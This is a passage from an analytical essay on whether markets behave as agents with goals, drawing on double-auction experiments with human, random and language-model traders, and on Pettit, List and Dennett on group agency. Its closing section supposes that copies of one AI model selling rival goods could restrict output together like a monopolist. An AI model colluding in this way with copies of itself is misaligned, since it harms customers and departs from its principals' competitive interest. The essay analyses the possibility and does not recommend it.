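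Wentworth and Lorell conclude that traders have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the market acts as if it had one utility function. They acknowledge that their argument is informal, that it assumes the traders agree about which offers are likely, and that bargaining might break down. They also ask economists why, if markets have no representative agent, nobody has got rich by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.

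Part of the answer is that contracts cost money to write and enforce, and that people hide what they want to get better terms. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either valuation might be higher, no voluntary scheme that needs no outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Soares is probably right about traders who can make any agreement at no cost, and he grants that many existing systems are far from that condition. AI agents might come closer to it than people do.

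Even then, the contracts would create the market's utility function rather than reveal an existing one. Gwen and Hugo could agree that she will pay him $7.50 if the price of wine rises to $2, which would keep their weights equal. If they had signed a similar contract when Gwen owned three quarters of everything, it would have fixed the weights at 3 to 1.

Agreements could also replace an unwanted maximand with a better one. Pigou's drivers could take turns on the bypass, so that each spends an hour on the road one day and half an hour the next. This would minimize total travel time instead of the potential, but something would have to stop the drivers from cheating, since each could still save half an hour by using the bridge on the wrong day. But the owners of the two springs could also agree to sell six crates instead of eight, which would gain them $4 together and cost their customers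 $14. If the customers could join the agreement, they could afford to pay the owners to keep selling eight.

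## Whether efficiency depends on what the traders want

Gwen and Hugo reach an efficient allocation because each keeps trading as long as they can gain by it. Laboratory markets let economists test how much of this self-interest a market needs to be efficient. The experimenter sets the traders' reservation prices and so can measure allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains that the traders realize. The experimenter can also replace the people with programs that want nothing.

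### Vernon Smith's market

In the 1940s the economist Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain in pairs. Prices varied widely, and the traders obtained only part of the possible gains. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith made one important change by letting everyone see every offer. He used a double auction. In the usual version, a buyer's new bid must be higher than the highest bid so far, a seller's new ask must be lower than the lowest ask, and a trade occurs when the two meet.

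Smith's first session had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. One buyer could pay up to $3.25 for a unit of an unnamed good, the next up to $3.00, and so on down to $0.75. The sellers' minimum prices covered the same range. Each trader knew only their own limit. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers were willing to trade, so that was the equilibrium price. If the buyer with the highest limit trades with the seller with the lowest, and the others pair off in order, the six trades bring gains of $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and $0, or $7.50 in total. Five trades are therefore enough for full efficiency. A seventh would lower the total to $7.00 at best, because it would bring in a buyer who values the good at no more than $1.75 and a seller who values it at no less than $2.25.

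The same people traded for five rounds. Duffy (2006) reports in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* that they made five trades in the first round, all below $2.00, at an average price of $1.80. In the last round they made six trades, at an average of $2.03. By Smith's measure, the typical distance of prices from $2.00 fell from 11.8% to 3.5%, or from about 24 cents to 7 cents, although nobody had told the traders what the equilibrium price was. They made seven trades in the fourth round, so they must have missed at least 50 cents of the possible gain. But later experimenters found the same rapid convergence many times, even with only three to five traders on each side.

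### Traders without motives

Smith's markets might have been efficient even if his traders had not been trying to make money and learning how to do it. Shyam Sunder came across this possibility while teaching a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University. As Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), his students had to write trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a program whose strategy took one line of code. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and its reservation price, and a seller asked a random amount between its reservation price and $200. A market of 12 such programs was so efficient that they spent months looking for a mistake in their software.

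Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared these programs with business students and with a second kind of program, which chose any price from the whole range even if it would make a loss. Duffy gives the average efficiencies:

| Traders | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random programs that could make a loss | 78.3% |
| Random programs that could not make a loss | 98.7% |
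| People | 97.6% |

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. They suggested that Adam Smith's invisible hand could produce a rational result even from irrational individuals.

A simpler auction shows how random bids can get goods to the people who value them most. Suppose a seller who has no use for a ticket sells it to the highest bidder. Ada, whose limit is $10, and one rival each bid a random amount between zero and their own limit.

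| Rival's limit | Chance that the rival wins | Gain lost if the rival wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10% | $8 | $0.80 |
| $5 | 25% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $8 | 40% | $2 | $0.80 |

A rival who values the ticket little seldom wins it, and little is lost when a rival who values it highly wins. If Ada has a great many rivals who all have the same limit, one of them will win more often, but the average loss is still at most $2.50, which leaves 75% of the possible gain. A lottery among that many people would almost always give the ticket to a rival, and nearly all of the gain would be lost if the rivals hardly valued it. Sunder reports the same 75% minimum for random bidders in this kind of auction, and 81% when sellers also post asks.

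The second figure also depends on letting traders try again. If a buyer who would pay up to $10 and a seller who would accept any price each name one random price between zero and $10, the bid will reach the ask only half the time. If they keep naming random prices, they will eventually trade.

The auction does not have to work perfectly either. *Institution vs. Behavior* (2023) simulated double auctions with random errors in the enforcement of four rules, and found that small amounts of error had relatively little effect on efficiency, prices or the number of trades.

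### Who imposes the ban on losses?

The random programs differed only in whether they could make a loss. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market has such a rule. An auctioneer has good reason to stop a buyer with $50 from bidding $60, since she could not pay. But suppose the good is worth only $30 to her. If she bids $40, the auctioneer has no reason to stop her, since she can pay and he cannot know what the good is worth to her. Only her own interest keeps her from making that bid. On this view, the programs that could not make a loss had a minimal form of individual rationality, the refusal to make a trade that leaves one worse off. The programs without it did much worse, so efficiency did depend on the traders' behaviour.

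This seems right, and Smith's market shows how much the restriction can matter. If bids and asks ignore reservation prices, a buyer who values the good at $3.25 is no more likely to trade than one who values it at $0.75, and each trade pairs a random buyer with a random seller. The average reservation price is $2.00 on both sides, so the average gain is zero. The loss-making programs presumably reached 78.3% because the typical buyer in their markets valued a unit at more than it cost the typical seller, so that figure does not measure what an auction's rules achieve alone.

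However, Gjerstad and Shachat go too far when they call individual rationality both necessary and sufficient for a Pareto-efficient result. Suppose that in Smith's market the buyer and seller with limits of $0.75 trade at that price, then the two with limits of $1.00 trade at $1.00, and so on up to $3.25. All 11 pairs have traded and nobody has made a loss, but the total gain is zero. The rules of the double auction allow this, but random bidders are very unlikely to trade this way. Buyers with high limits tend to make the highest bids and sellers with low limits the lowest asks, so they usually trade with each other early.

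Gjerstad and Shachat rely on a theorem that Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter published in 1975. If there are no externalities and people make random proposals that would leave none of them worse off, they eventually reach a Pareto-efficient allocation. But in the theorem, they can keep trading after each exchange. After the three bargained ticket trades, for instance, Cleo could still sell her ticket to Finn. Laboratory auctions usually forbid resale, so a good that goes to the wrong buyer stays with that buyer. Traders' refusal to take losses is then not enough to make the outcome efficient, which also depends on how the auction ranks offers.

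Sunder has since put his conclusion more cautiously, saying that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient for efficiency. He describes the no-loss condition as so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a budget constraint. Even "pursuit" may be too strong a word for bidding at random up to a limit. The auction requires offers to depend on reservation prices, but it does not matter why they do. Ada may bid no more than $10 because she is prudent or because a programmer has capped her bids.

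With AI agents, the cap could be a real budget. A family that values a ticket at $10 might give its agent exactly $10 and have the payment software block anything more. Gjerstad and Shachat call it unnatural to assume that buyers never carry more money than the good is worth to them. That is true of people who carry their own money, but a principal has an obvious reason to limit an agent this way.

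### Efficient trades at erratic prices

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in their random markets converged to the equilibrium. The evidence against them is stronger here. Gjerstad and Shachat compared how widely prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. They imagine a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract just after opening, the next pays $371 ten minutes later and a third pays $736. They argue that nobody would say this market had converged just because the last trade of the day happened to be near the equilibrium price, especially if the same thing happened again the next day.

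Prices in the random markets do become less erratic during each period, but this has a mechanical explanation. Duffy points out that the buyers with the highest limits and the sellers with the lowest usually trade first, which leaves the remaining traders a narrower range of prices. Paul Brewer and colleagues tested this by giving traders new units to buy or sell as soon as they had traded, so that the range never narrowed. The random programs' prices then no longer tended to converge, while people's still did.

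The average price among random traders also depends partly on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* showed that when the curves are not mirror images of each other, the average can be far from the equilibrium price.

Traders do not need to be very clever to do better. In a model that Gjerstad and Shachat discuss, each seller uses past offers to estimate how likely buyers are to accept each possible ask, then chooses the ask with the highest expected profit. Buyers do the same with bids. The median standard deviation is 1.74, almost the same as for people. Ladley (2012) explains in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that if a feature of real markets does not appear when the traders are random, the market mechanism alone cannot account for it. Stable prices therefore seem to require traders who remember past offers.

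This separates two of the senses in which a market might have an end. Among random traders, the total gain is very nearly a maximand, but the equilibrium price is not a regulated state. If someone pays far too much, no one learns from it, and the next price is as likely to be wrong as before. The total gain can still be high because the price determines only how a buyer and a seller divide the gain from their trade. But over a longer period, erratic prices could reduce efficiency. A farmer who has just sold wheat for $736 may plant more of it than one who has just sold it for $371, even though market conditions are the same.

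Some markets also require more judgement than Smith's. Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox studied sellers who pay a large cost if they produce anything, so they have to guess how many others will produce. Duffy reports that people were much less efficient in this market than in an ordinary double auction, and that random programs did significantly worse than people.

Information also matters in financial markets. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated trading in a single asset by language models and by "noise traders", who bought and sold random amounts. As language models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's underlying value.

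### Language models in Smith's market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that can reason about prices are at least as efficient as random programs. It put language models in Smith's market, with the same numbers of buyers and sellers (11 each) and the same reservation prices. Each of the five rounds had up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software randomly chose an agent that had not yet traded in that round, showed it the best bid, the best ask and the history of offers, and invited it to make an offer. The prompt told agents to maximize their profit and never to trade at a loss, but the market did not enforce the ban.

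Every agent in a market was a copy of the same model. The researchers ran ten markets for each of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows average efficiency, with the average number of trades in brackets.

| Round | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% (2.6) | 83% (5.4) | 79% (5.5) |
| 2 | 59% (3.8) | 70% (4.6) | 86% (5.7) |
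| 3 | 56% (3.0) | 66% (3.9) | 89% (5.7) |
| 4 | 36% (2.2) | 58% (3.3) | 89% (5.8) |
| 5 | 67% (3.5) | 72% (4.1) | 91% (6.2) |

Only the smallest model improved steadily, as Smith's traders had. Its price dispersion fell from 27.6 to 11.7, still more than three times the 3.5 that people reached. Efficiency in Gemini's markets fell three times in a row, then partly recovered in the last round. None of the three models came close to the 98.7% efficiency that Gode and Sunder's random programs achieved, although those programs traded in different markets with different time limits.

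Struski and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the way the agents haggled. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, a buyer who values the good at $3.00 could accept the ask and gain 50 cents. The agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent instead, here by bidding $1.51. Closing the gap at that rate takes 100 offers, but 300 turns allow only 50 for each of the six equilibrium trades. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap had almost closed, and rounds ended while profitable trades were still available.

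Reluctance to settle explains GPT-5.4's results better than the others'. Gemini agents were the most willing to settle, and on average accepted an offer when the gap was still about 50 cents. In GPT-5.4 mini's markets, buyers accepted at a gap of about 25 cents, and sellers mostly waited for it to close. If reluctance were the whole explanation, Gemini's markets should have been the most efficient, but GPT-5.4 mini's were more efficient in every round after the first.

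The experiment may also have encouraged the haggling. The prompt instructed buyers to buy at the lowest possible price and sellers to sell at the highest. It mentioned that a cap on orders could end the round but did not give its size. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have produced more trades, but reply that a slow market is inefficient until it reaches equilibrium. That is fair, but their figures still depend on the particular time limit as well as the agents' behaviour. Their comparison with people is also rough, because it sets averages over ten runs beside a single session of Smith's.

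The agents were bad at pursuing profit, which is different from caring about it too much. A buyer who is still raising its bid by one cent when the round ends makes no profit. An agent that was good at maximizing its expected profit would weigh a better price against the risk of missing the trade, but judging by Struski and colleagues' description, these agents gave that risk little weight. Their offers worked less well for the market than random offers had in Gode and Sunder's. Struski and colleagues add that one-cent price cuts, which others have read as a sign of collusion, may only reflect this habit of changing offers one cent at a time.

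### Newer models and fuller information

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including newer, stronger ones such as GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in a different kind of double auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one final price without seeing the others' prices. Software ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, then pairs them in that order. Each pair trades halfway between its two prices, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the ask.

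In one version, agents knew their own reservation price and how the buyers and sellers ranked, but not the others' exact reservation prices. In another, they knew those too.

| Model | Efficiency with rankings only | Efficiency with exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

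In the ticket market, for example, if Ada knows that Dan would sell for $3, she may bid only $6, although she would pay $10. If Dan knows her limit, he may ask $7. Suppose Ben and Cleo bid $5.50 and $5, and Eve and Finn ask $7.50 and $8. The bids and asks are in the right order, so the software pairs Ada with Dan and Ben with Eve, as it should. But the highest bid, $6, is below the lowest ask, $7, so nobody trades and the whole $10 of possible gain is lost.

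Erdogan and colleagues found this pattern in their data. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairings would have produced more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. When the limits were exact, sellers set their asking prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with nearly every model. The damage was greatest where even the least valuable efficient trade would have brought a large gain, because traders had more to bargain over.

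The figures are low partly because nobody could try again. In Smith's auction, Ada and Dan could have raised and lowered their offers until the offers met.

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both experiments. It reached between 58% and 83% efficiency in Smith's market and about 97% in the sealed auction when agents knew only the rankings. The auctions differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but the low figures in Smith's market cannot be a fixed property of the model. The sealed auctions also do not show how the newer models would behave in Smith's market, where they would have to decide when to stop haggling.

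### Dividing the credit

In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) concludes from Gode and Sunder's work that market structure accounts for most of a market's efficiency, and adds that rules matter even more when the traders are software whose aims may be hard to see. The results with language models support the second point better than the first. Under the same rules in the same market, average efficiency in a round ranged from 36% to 91% depending on the model.

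There is therefore no general answer to how much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules and how much from its traders. The rules determine which offers take priority, how often traders can revise them and when trading ends. The reservation prices against which we measure efficiency come from the traders or their principals, not from the rules, and they can affect the auction only through the offers it receives. Every bid from a random bidder with a limit reveals something about that limit, but a strategic bidder may reveal less, because hiding the limit can get them a better price.

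Random bidders also make different mistakes, so when one bids too little, another may soon bid more. Agents that share a model may all make the same mistake, for instance by holding out at the same time. But mixing models did not remove the problem in the sealed auctions. Erdogan and colleagues tried six combinations of two models, and all six did worse when agents knew one another's exact limits, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

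If traders bid honestly, a market's rules can make it efficient nearly on their own. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that, under general conditions, repeated double auctions lead towards a competitive equilibrium when everyone bids the prices at which they are indifferent between trading and not trading. It also notes that real traders often bid less than that.

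A market's rules can give traders a reason to bid honestly. Aldridge describes a method that Preston McAfee proposed in 1992, which sets the price from the offers of people who do not trade and cancels the least valuable trade when necessary. In the ticket market, the price would be $6.50, halfway between Cleo's $6 and Finn's $7. Ada would pay $6.50 whether she bid $7 or $10, so she would gain nothing by understating the ticket's value to her. If she bid below $6.50, she would go without a ticket. An agent that wanted profit and understood these rules would bid its true limit, but one that bid low out of habit would still lose the trade.

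## Whether a market is an agent with goals

An auction can achieve nearly all the possible gains from trade even when the bidders act at random and want nothing. The market as a whole might still have goals, since a person is also made of cells that want nothing. Most people who think groups can have goals have firms or states in mind. Whether markets can have goals too depends on what counts as an agent.

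### Pettit's dilemma

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential account of what an agent is in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They say an agent represents how its surroundings are, has a specification of how they should be, and acts when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot on a table of cylinders that rolls up to any cylinder that falls over and stands it upright.

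In 2014, Pettit used two tests to tell an agent from a system that merely produces an orderly result. An agent keeps pursuing its end when its situation changes, as the robot does when somebody knocks over a different cylinder. It also does so when something changes inside it. For example, a robot with a jammed left arm might use its right one. If the manager who sets a firm's prices falls ill, a colleague takes over, because the staff know what the firm is trying to do.

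Pettit considered two groups that might seem to be agents. The first is traders in a commodity market, who find the prices at which supply equals demand, as if finding them were the market's aim. The second is drivers in heavy traffic who block an ambulance. Each driver only wants to get home, but if the cars ahead closed the gap every time the ambulance tried to change lanes, somebody watching from a bridge might think the traffic was trying to stop it.

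His argument against treating either group as an agent runs roughly as follows:

1. A group acts only through its members, so any pattern in what it does must come from them.
2. Either the pattern follows from desires that the members have anyway, or it does not.
3. If it does, those desires explain it. The pattern is only as robust as they are, and a group agent adds nothing to the explanation.
4. If it does not, only the members' commitment to the group could explain why they keep to the pattern.
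5. Traders and drivers have no such commitment.
6. Therefore neither the market nor the traffic is an agent.

Pettit (2023) has since distinguished five elements of group agency: the group pursues a purpose flexibly, individuals acquiesce, they authorize a voice for the group, they construct that voice, and the group can commit itself. The ticket market clearly lacks most of these. Ada can hold a ticket agency to its promise of a seat, but nobody can make a promise on behalf of the ticket market. The robot cannot make promises either. The last four elements may therefore rule out that a market is the same kind of agent as a firm, without ruling out that it is the same kind as the robot.

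### Does the pattern depend on the wish for gain?

Pettit's third premise implies that a market's pattern is only as robust as the traders' wish for gain. Yet when Gode and Sunder replaced the traders with random programs that had no such wish, the market stayed almost as efficient. The market therefore seems to pass Pettit's second test, since it kept producing nearly the same result after all its parts were replaced.

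Pettit has a good reply. His example was a market that finds clearing prices, but prices among the random programs remained erratic. Sunder himself concludes that some market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence and others do not. The efficient programs also could not trade at a loss, a restriction that partly substituted for the wish for gain that people have. Pettit could therefore replace "desires" in his premise with "dispositions", since we do not need a group agent to explain why a trader refuses to pay more than its limit.

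Surviving a change is also different from responding to one. The robot with the jammed arm uses its other arm in a new way to reach the cylinder. Random bidders do nothing new when some of them leave or start to bid badly. The market stays efficient for the same sort of reason that a table stays up when a carpenter replaces its oak legs with pine.

However, each cell in a person's brain also acts on its own dispositions, without any commitment to the person. If that were enough to make a larger agent unnecessary, the repaired premise would make people unnecessary too. Pettit can say that his premise applies only when the parts are themselves agents, as traders are, but he then needs to explain why a group of agents should have to meet a stricter condition than a group of cells.

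### Rationality without a shared standpoint

List and Pettit's main examples are groups that have to reach a common view. Suppose the three directors of a supporters' club agree that they should hire a coach to take members to a match if and only if the match will go ahead and enough members will pay.

| Director | Will the match go ahead? | Will enough members pay? | Should the club hire a coach? |
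|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jack | Yes | No | No |
| Kim | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit's preferred remedy, with some qualifications, is to vote on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third from the results. The club then hires the coach although two of its three directors think it should not. List and Pettit argue that in such cases a group has attitudes that we cannot simply infer from those of its members.

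Gaus (2012), in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality*, objects that this is only one model of how a group can be rational. He calls it constructivist and contrasts it with an ecological approach inspired by Hayek, Vernon Smith and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. The distinction comes from Smith's Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002). People use constructivist rationality when they reason out what to do or design an institution. Practices and rules are ecologically rational when they work well even though nobody reasoned them out beforehand.

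On the ecological view, a group can be rational without forming a shared judgment. If Kim expects the match to be cancelled, she can sell her ticket to Jack, who expects it to go ahead. They don't have to settle who is right, and the price they agree on depends on both opinions. Unlike the ticket market, the club's directors need a procedure for settling disagreements, because they cannot both hire a coach and not hire one.

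This is a good reason not to judge every group by the standards of a committee, but it shows at most that a market can make good use of what its members know. It does not show that the market has goals, and Gaus's defence of group rationality does not require the market to have them. To be an agent in List and Pettit's sense, a market would also need something that represents its surroundings and something that specifies how they should be.

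Prices seem the best candidate for the representations, since the price of tin rises when tin becomes scarce. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* shows that prices, which one might think of as a market's beliefs, are a poor guide to what the market will do. At the same prices, a market may accept or refuse an outside offer depending on which traders are rich, just as the dealer who offered wine for cheese got different answers from Gwen and Hugo. A defender could call the price the market's belief and the distribution of wealth its desire. But people ordinarily act to satisfy their desires, and nothing in the market acts to satisfy the distribution of wealth.

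The philosopher Lars Moen doubts that ascribing agency even to organized groups helps us to predict or explain what they do. He argues that List and Pettit underrate strategic behaviour among members. For example, Jack does not want the club to hire the coach. If the directors vote on the first two questions, he can pretend to think that the match will be cancelled. The majority then answers no to the first question, and the club does not hire the coach. Jack's desire explains this better than anything the club believes. If many committees work this way, Pettit's third premise applies to them too, and there are fewer group agents than he supposes, but this gives us no reason to think that a market is one.

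### Predicting a market as if it had goals

Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance better supports the view that markets are agents. We take this stance toward something when we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act rationally on them. People do this with chess programs, because predicting a move from the program's code would take far too long. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires. In his essay *True Believers*, he added that the stance must let us predict something we couldn't already predict without it. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilized world, but we already knew that it would stay there.

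The same essay describes Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone, including each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for shares. Dennett argues that they still miss something real if they do not see that many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A defender of market agency can make the same argument about traders and prices. Someone who knew only about Ada's brother and Dan's train fare would miss that many other groups of traders, with other reasons for buying and selling, would have produced the same price.

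This is true, but economists already describe the pattern with supply and demand curves, without attributing beliefs or desires to the market. The intentional stance is useful here only if it helps us predict something the curves do not, or predict the same things more easily.

Zarncke (2026), in the LessWrong essay *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, offers possible evidence that markets are agents. When a government caps a price, shortages and queues appear, quality falls, and some buyers make side payments. Buyers may have to spend time, take risks or use personal connections to get what they want. When a currency collapses, people continue to trade using goods or foreign money. Zarncke suggests that this looks more like a response than a breakdown.

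The ticket market illustrates such a response. Suppose the football club caps the price at $4 and each hour in a queue costs a buyer $1. Only Dan will sell. Ben would wait up to four hours, because he values the ticket at $4 more than its price, so Ada must be willing to wait slightly longer. If she queues for four hours and Ben doesn't queue, the ticket costs her about $8 in money and time, more than it would have cost without the cap. Demand again equals supply, but the total gain has fallen from $10 to $3, because there is one trade instead of two and Ada's waiting benefits nobody.

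The traders might instead evade the cap. Ben could pay Eve $4 openly and slip her another $2.50 in an envelope. If Ada and Dan did the same, the total gain would again be $10. If the market had that total as its goal, we would expect something to steer the traders from queueing to secret payments. But whether they pay secretly depends on how likely the club is to catch them and how much each of them would mind. We can predict more from supply and demand and these facts about individuals than from the idea that the market will find a way around the cap.

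Zarncke proposes four signs of agency that an observer could check without asking whether a market thinks:

- It persists and adapts to changes in its environment.
- Its past affects its future in ways that do not reduce to any single actor.
- Different interventions produce different, structured responses.
- It recovers after a disruption instead of merely weakening.

Markets often show all four signs. As Zarncke points out, contracts, inventories and expectations carry a market's past forward. But many rivers show all four signs too. A river adjusts its course to the land, and old floods have shaped the channel that guides the next one. It forms a lake behind a dam, flows faster between walls, and cuts a new channel after a landslide. These signs are therefore too weak to separate agents from other self-regulating systems. Zarncke treats the market as a test case for theories of agency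 and does not claim to have a confident answer.

A commenter on the essay objected that a market's behaviour is only one way of adding up the interactions of many individuals, and that it is somewhat predictable because people are alike. The first part of this objection would also rule out people as agents, since a person's behaviour comes from the interactions of many cells. The second part is stronger because it explains the market's predictability without a goal. Another comment cited a 2012 *Harvard Business Review* article as showing that the invisible hand is not an agent, but added that the article probably shows only that markets are less efficient than the metaphor implies. Inefficiency would not rule out agency, since many agents are bad at getting what they want.

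### A stricter behavioural test

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) express the behavioural approach mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group that may seem to act as one although its members have different objectives. Their test compares a detailed model, which contains every member, with a simple one, which treats the group as a single agent that responds rationally to its circumstances. If we change something in the detailed model, such as a member's preferences, and make the corresponding change in the simple one, both should predict the same outcome.

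Their main example, which bears directly on Pettit's dilemma, is an actor-critic system, a learning program with two parts. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose such a system sends out delivery vans and receives a reward for fast deliveries. If a road floods, deliveries slow down, the critic predicts less reward for using that road, and the actor sends the vans another way. Neither part has fast deliveries as its objective, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, we can correctly model the pair as one agent that maximizes the reward.

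Everything the pair does follows from the objectives of the actor and the critic, and neither is committed to the pair as a whole. By Pettit's third premise, we therefore do not need a larger agent to explain what the pair does. But the pair has an incentive to influence the state of the world on which the reward depends. When we apply a standard method for finding incentives in a single agent to the actor and the critic separately, the results suggest that neither has this incentive. So even if Pettit is right that the parts explain the whole, we can miss an incentive of the pair by looking only at the parts.

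The test can also fail. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. For comparison, they also predicted that pollution would stay at its original level.

| How each country decides | Error when countries are treated as agents | Error when no change is predicted |
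|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The same citizens can therefore look more or less like one agent depending on the rules they use to decide. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it suggests that we should ask whether a particular market is an agent with goals, instead of asking about markets in general.

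Anything maximizes an objective that gives every outcome the same value, so Jørgensen and colleagues rule out trivial cases like Dennett's lectern by also requiring that a non-trivial agent change how it acts in some circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member's rule stays fixed whatever rules the others follow. Random bidders follow such rules. If a market of them meets the other conditions, its high efficiency does not make it an agent even by this behavioural standard.

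Some markets with more responsive traders would pass. The two owners of mineral springs behave as if one person were maximizing their market's potential. If customers become willing to pay $3 more for every crate, each owner brings five crates instead of four, as that imaginary person would have chosen. The wine and cheese market, where Gwen and Hugo wanted different mixtures, fails if we look for a single consumer with fixed tastes, because no such consumer would make their combined choices.

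The springs pass Jørgensen and colleagues' test because their maximand still predicts their behaviour when circumstances change, as many maximands do not. But neither the owners nor their customers want that quantity, and nothing in the market keeps track of it. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. Their test is useful for predicting what a group will do, but it does not distinguish an agent's goal from a maximand that keeps predicting behaviour as circumstances change.

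### The polluting factories

When the same behaviour would serve two possible ends, we cannot tell from that behaviour which one something is pursuing. A dog that runs to the kitchen every evening may want its owner or its dinner. We can find out by putting the dinner in the garden while the owner stays in the kitchen, and seeing where the dog goes.

In a competitive market without externalities, market clearing and efficiency coincide. If a mix-up leaves Cleo with Ben's ticket and no one can reverse it, Ben will buy it from her, and the allocation will be efficient again. With pollution, market clearing and efficiency can differ. Suppose several small factories make paint and take its price as given. When they make q barrels a day, one more barrel is worth $100 − q to some buyer and costs $20 + q to make. These amounts are equal at 40 barrels, so the market clears at a price of $60. But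 the fumes from each barrel cost the neighbours $20, which neither the factories nor their customers pay. Including that cost, one more barrel costs $40 + q, so the efficient output is 30 barrels.

If the factories raise their price from $60 to $70, they want to sell 50 barrels but customers want only 30. Unsold paint piles up, and each factory has reason to cut its price until it is back to $60.

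Next, disturb the pollution. Suppose the filters on the chimneys fail, and each barrel now costs the neighbours $40.

| Harm per barrel | Barrels sold | Efficient number | Net gain from barrels sold | Largest possible net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $20 | 40 | 30 | $800 | $900 |
| $40 | 40 | 20 | $0 | $400 |

After the filters fail, the harm to the neighbours cancels out all the gains to the factories and their customers. But the price stays at $60 and the factories still sell 40 barrels, because nothing has changed for the buyers or sellers. No process within the market moves output closer to the efficient level, so market clearing is a regulated state here but efficiency is not.

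A defender could reply that the neighbours could sue the factories or pay them to make less paint. If they can do so cheaply, output will fall when the filters fail, and efficiency may become a regulated state too. But this happens because the neighbours have become parties to the bargain.

Clearing is not the market's goal either. Each factory owner cuts prices to sell their own paint, and needs no knowledge of supply and demand to do so. If the owners became too proud to sell for less than $70, unsold paint would keep piling up unless a newcomer saw a profit in undercutting them, because nobody would cut prices just to clear the market. Some markets don't even return to clearing when disturbed, as Scarf's circling prices show.

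### When the traders are copies of one model

Pettit's premises were about people, whose desires are mostly their own and who seldom have obligations to a market. AI agents get their objectives from training and instructions, and one developer or operator can change the objectives of thousands of agents at once. Pettit's fifth premise, that the traders have no commitment to the group, may therefore be false for AI agents.

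Two copies of one AI model can work for rival principals as faithfully as two graduates of the same law school can. But copies may have a reason to act together that other rivals lack. Jørgensen and colleagues note that different kinds of rationality may matter when agents interact with copies of themselves or can inspect one another's parameters. They also show that a group may fail to be a collective agent when each member makes its best response to the others, but be one when the members reason differently.

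Suppose that copies of one model sell the water from the two springs, and each wants only its own principal's profit. If each takes the other's output as given, each brings four crates and earns $16. But a copy might reason that the other will make the same decision it does. It would then bring three crates, and each would earn $18. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since either copy could earn $20 by bringing four crates while the other brought three. If both reason this way, they behave like a single monopolist, although neither has any commitment to the other.

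Pettit's second test distinguishes this from a real commitment. If a program that always brings four crates replaces one copy, the remaining copy no longer has reason to expect its partner to match its choice, so it also brings four. A copy committed to the sellers' joint profit would bring only two, to keep the total at six. It would earn $12 instead of $16, but the sellers together would still earn $36. The copies pass the first test, because they would adjust together to a change in demand, but they fail the second, because the remaining copy does not make up for a change inside the group.

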